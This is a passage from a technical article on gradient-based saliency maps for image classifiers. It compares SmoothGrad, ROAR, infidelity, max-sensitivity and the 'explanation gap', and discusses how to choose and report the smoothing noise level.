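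However, ROAR tests a newly trained network, not the one the map explains. Suppose two pixels both reveal the class, and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map would highlight that pixel alone. After its removal, a new network would learn to use the second pixel, and accuracy would not fall. The shape of the blanked region can also reveal the class, which helps the new network and makes a good map look poor. ROAR therefore measures how much class information the image loses when the pixels are removed, which only partly overlaps with what the original network used. It also requires training a new network for every method and every share of pixels removed, which limits its use.

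### Predicting the effect of a change

Infidelity, one of two measures that Yeh and others introduced in 2019, tests the original network without retraining. It treats the map φ as a set of slopes and asks how well they predict the effect of a random change I to the input:

E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

The first term is the drop in score that the map predicts when I is subtracted from the input, and the second is the actual drop. Lower values are better.

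Sarpong and Commey give a formula for the map that minimises infidelity. If the changes are Gaussian with standard deviation s in every input, it becomes

E[I(f(x) − f(x − I))]/s².

The term with f(x) averages to zero because I has mean zero. Since −I has the same distribution as I, the remaining term equals E[I f(x + I)]/s². By Stein's identity, this is the gradient of the smoothed model at noise level s. So if the tester's changes have the same noise level as SmoothGrad, no other map can score better than SmoothGrad's expected map.

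With a different noise level, the ranking can reverse. For the two-input function at (0, 0), the infidelity in millionths is:

| Map | Changes with s = 0.005 | Changes with s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, (1, 2.5) | 0.24 | 15,500 |
| SmoothGrad at σ = 0.05, (1, 0.11) | 134 | 1,220 |
| Blank map, (0, 0) | 172 | 3,750 |

The raw gradient is almost perfect for small changes to the input. For larger changes, it does worse than a blank map because it predicts effects that are far too big. An infidelity score therefore means little without a description of the changes used to compute it.

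On ResNet50, Satkiewicz and colleagues measured an average infidelity of 83 for the raw gradient, 67 for both SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 6 for their own soft-gated method. The standard deviations were 68 for the raw gradient and 58 for SmoothGrad. With 1,000 images, the difference between their averages is several times its statistical error, but it is a poor guide to any single image. Infidelity depends on a map's scale as well as its pattern, as the blank map shows, so part of the soft-gated method's large advantage could come from scale if the maps were not brought to a common one first.

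They also removed patches of the image and correlated the change in the score with the attribution the patches had received. The average correlation was 0.24 for the raw gradient and 0.33 for SmoothGrad. This is evidence that averaging helps predict the effect of sizeable changes, though both correlations are weak.

The second measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map when the input moves by up to a distance r. In the two-input example, the second entry of the raw gradient ranges from −2.5 to 2.5, while SmoothGrad's ranges from −0.11 to 0.11. Like a certificate for a map, a low max-sensitivity shows only that the map is stable. Yeh and others proved that smoothing a map lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity. Smoothing can therefore make a map more stable without making it less faithful, if fidelity means predicting the effect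 of changes across a neighbourhood. If fidelity means matching the base model's slope at the input itself, any averaging that changes the map makes it less faithful.

According to Sarpong and Commey, the common measures of faithfulness agree only weakly, and a method that ranks first on one often ranks last on another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where the results differ.

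### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues try to measure directly how much smoothing removes. Their account uses two frequency spectra. One describes the map as an image, in which isolated bright pixels produce high spatial frequencies and broad patches produce low ones. The other describes the network as a function of pixel values, in which sharp transitions in the score produce high frequencies.

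Their main theorem is that, for data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, a network with more high frequencies in its spectrum also has more in the spectrum of its gradient map. Roughly, because the pixel values change gradually, a jump in the gradient from one pixel to the next must come from a sharp transition in the network. The graininess of a raw map would then be a sign of how the network works, not a flaw in the method.

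They summarise a map's graininess by its expected frequency,

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where S(ω) is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency ω. Before computing it, they replace the gradient entries with their ranks, so that a few very large entries do not dominate.

The experiments testing this link used plain convolutional networks with softplus units, (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βz)), in place of ReLUs. These units approach ReLUs as β grows. The networks were trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ten random starts for each dataset. In every case, the expected frequency rose on average as β increased. In further tests, depth made little difference to the high frequencies, while batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations, increased them considerably.

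The explanation gap is the squared difference between the gradients of the original model f and of the surrogate f̃ that an explanation method implicitly uses, added up over the data:

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

For the raw gradient, f̃ is f itself and the gap is zero. For SmoothGrad, f̃ is the smoothed model. In terms of frequencies, the gap is proportional to

∫ ω² |f̂(ω) − f̃̂(ω)|² dω,

where the hats denote Fourier transforms. Gaussian averaging multiplies each frequency by exp(−σ²ω²/2), as in the earlier filter calculation, so the difference is f̂(ω)(1 − exp(−σ²ω²/2)). Low frequencies contribute almost nothing, and the gap consists mainly of the sharp transitions that the averaging removed. For the two-input function, the average squared difference is 0.04 at σ = 0.01 and 2.9 at σ = 0.05, close to its maximum of 3.1.

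The surrogate is usually not available as a separate function, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use the change in expected frequency as a stand-in for the gap. The table shows averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000 as in their paper:

| Network | EF of the raw gradient | EF of SmoothGrad | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLUs, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
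| The same with softplus units (β = 0.9) | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

The difference between SmoothGrad and the raw map depends heavily on the network. SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 27% on the plain ReLU network, 6% on ResNet-50 and less than 1% on the vision transformer. On both ImageNet networks, Grad-CAM had the largest gap of the methods tested, at 0.130 and 0.041.

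The estimated gap can miss large differences, though, because it compares only the average fineness of two maps. Shifting every highlighted pixel sideways would leave it almost unchanged. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this invariance as an advantage, but it means that a map highlighting the wrong part of the picture would have an estimated gap close to zero. Integrated Gradients has an estimated gap of only 0.007 on the plain ReLU network, although it averages gradients along a path from a blank image and multiplies them by the input. SmoothGrad's estimated gap of 0.001 on the transformer is therefore weak evidence that its map matches the raw one.

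The theory also made one wrong prediction, that transformers trained on Imagenette would have a higher expected frequency with ReLUs than with GELUs, which are smoother. The measured values were 0.239 with ReLUs and 0.248 with GELUs.

More fundamentally, the gap is measured against the raw gradient, so it cannot show that the raw gradient is the better explanation. It measures how much of the model's behaviour SmoothGrad leaves out. As with infidelity, whether that behaviour belongs in the explanation depends on the size of the input changes the user cares about.

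### Training a smoother network

One way to avoid the gap is to train a network whose own gradient is smooth. In the table above, the raw gradient of the softplus network has an expected frequency of 0.202, lower than the 0.286 that SmoothGrad reached on the ReLU version. The raw gradient involves no surrogate, so the gap is exactly zero.

To compare networks at the same accuracy, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training when validation accuracy reached 60% on Imagenette, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on Fashion-MNIST. When they let training on Imagenette continue, the networks with smoother units ended up less accurate, and the link between sharper units and grainier maps became less clear. Since 60% is low for a ten-class dataset on which good networks exceed 95%, it is uncertain how much of the benefit would remain in a network accurate enough for practical use.

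Evidence conflicts on the effect of training with noisy images. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that it made maps cleaner, but Mehrpanah and colleagues report, without giving figures, that Gaussian noise in training had a negligible effect on the spectrum. The two may have used different noise levels, or people judging maps by eye may respond to something other than fine detail. The question matters for randomised smoothing because its base models are normally trained on noisy images.

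*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines adversarial training with a Gaussian blur inside the network. The blur is a fixed filter that averages neighbouring positions in a feature map, usually after the first block of layers, and it adds no random noise. The network then adds a learned mixture of the blurred maps back to the originals.

They compared three versions of each network on 1,000 test images that all three classified correctly. The table shows results for raw gradient maps. Output instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the network's output, and lower is better. The deletion score measures how quickly accuracy falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, and higher is better:

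| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Output instability | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 89.9 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | adversarial | 79.9 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | adversarial with blur | 80.3 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.9 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | adversarial | 80.5 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | adversarial with blur | 80.8 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | ordinary | 96.3 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
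| | adversarial | 70.8 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | adversarial with blur | 66.6 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable when noise was added to the image. But it increased output instability on all three datasets, so a map could change noticeably while the output barely changed. The blur reversed most of this increase on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary networks remained the most stable on this measure. The deletion score improved clearly only on Imagenette, where accuracy was 30 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's.

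Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.1 for ordinary training, 3.0 for adversarial training and 3.3 with the blur. The average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.0, 3.1 and 3.1, in the same order. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the maps from the blurred network easiest to understand, 27% chose adversarial training and 15% chose ordinary training.

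The students placed more trust in networks that are about 10 points less accurate on these datasets. They rated how the maps looked and could not check whether the network used the highlighted pixels. The study also left out SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary network, so it does not show whether changing the training works better than averaging afterwards.

Training a smoother network removes the gap between the model and its average, but only by replacing the original model. This suits someone who is still choosing which network to deploy and can accept lower accuracy.

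### Choosing and reporting the noise level

Smilkov and colleagues chose their recommended noise level, 10% to 20% of the input range, by eye. People who choose by eye will tend to pick the level at which the map highlights what they expected to see.

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) tries to replace this judgement with a rule. It describes SmoothGrad as a sampled estimate of a mollified function, meaning a function smoothed by convolution with a narrow kernel. It proves that the estimate converges to the gradient of the smoothed function when a general kernel replaces the Gaussian. The paper's definition of a mollifier requires a kernel that is zero beyond some distance, which excludes Gaussians, but the convergence result holds for them too.

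The rule sets σ so that each noise value stays within a distance r of zero with a chosen probability c:

σ = r/Φ⁻¹((1 + c)/2).

The paper suggests setting r to the largest value in the dataset minus the mean. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a mean of 0.5, r is 0.5, so σ is 0.26 for c = 95% and 0.19 for c = 99%. These levels are at or above the top of the 2017 range.

The rule is meant to keep noisy values within the range of the data, but it does this only for pixels near the mean. On MNIST, where most pixels are black, half of all noise values push a black pixel below zero, whatever σ is. The rule also doesn't depend on the network, so it gives the same σ for a model that varies slowly and for one with many sharp transitions.

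The paper also compared the Gaussian with four other kernels on three ImageNet networks, scoring how well the maps matched the object's position. The raw gradient scored 0.64, SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise scored 0.70, and the other kernels scored between 0.67 and 0.69. Averaging made more difference than the shape of the noise. But this score is also high for maps that highlight the object when the network relies on the background, so it cannot be used to choose σ for fidelity to the network.

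The choice of σ should depend on the question the explanation has to answer. If the smoothed model is in use, the explanation should use the same σ as the predictions. With soft smoothing, SmoothGrad then matches the gradient of the averaged scores except for sampling error. If the base model is in use, σ should match the size of the changes the user wants to know about. For changes too small to see, that may mean a σ of 0.01 or the raw gradient. For larger changes, the map should be presented with its noise level, as the average effect of changes of that size.

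Showing maps at several noise levels, including zero, lets readers see which features depend on the noise level. A pixel that stands out at every level is safer to interpret than one that appears only at 20%. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report the noise distribution, number of samples, random seeds and estimated sampling error. Authors should also state which score they explain and whether they kept the signs of the gradients, took absolute values or clipped the map for display. The checklist requires at least one randomisation test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.

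SmoothGrad already runs the base model on every noisy copy, so computing the share of copies that keep the model's original prediction takes almost no extra work. In the narrow-interval example, when the original prediction is B and σ = 0.15, only 2.7% of the copies are still in class B, so nearly all the gradients come from inputs with a different label. For most copies to keep the label, σ would have to be below 0.0074.
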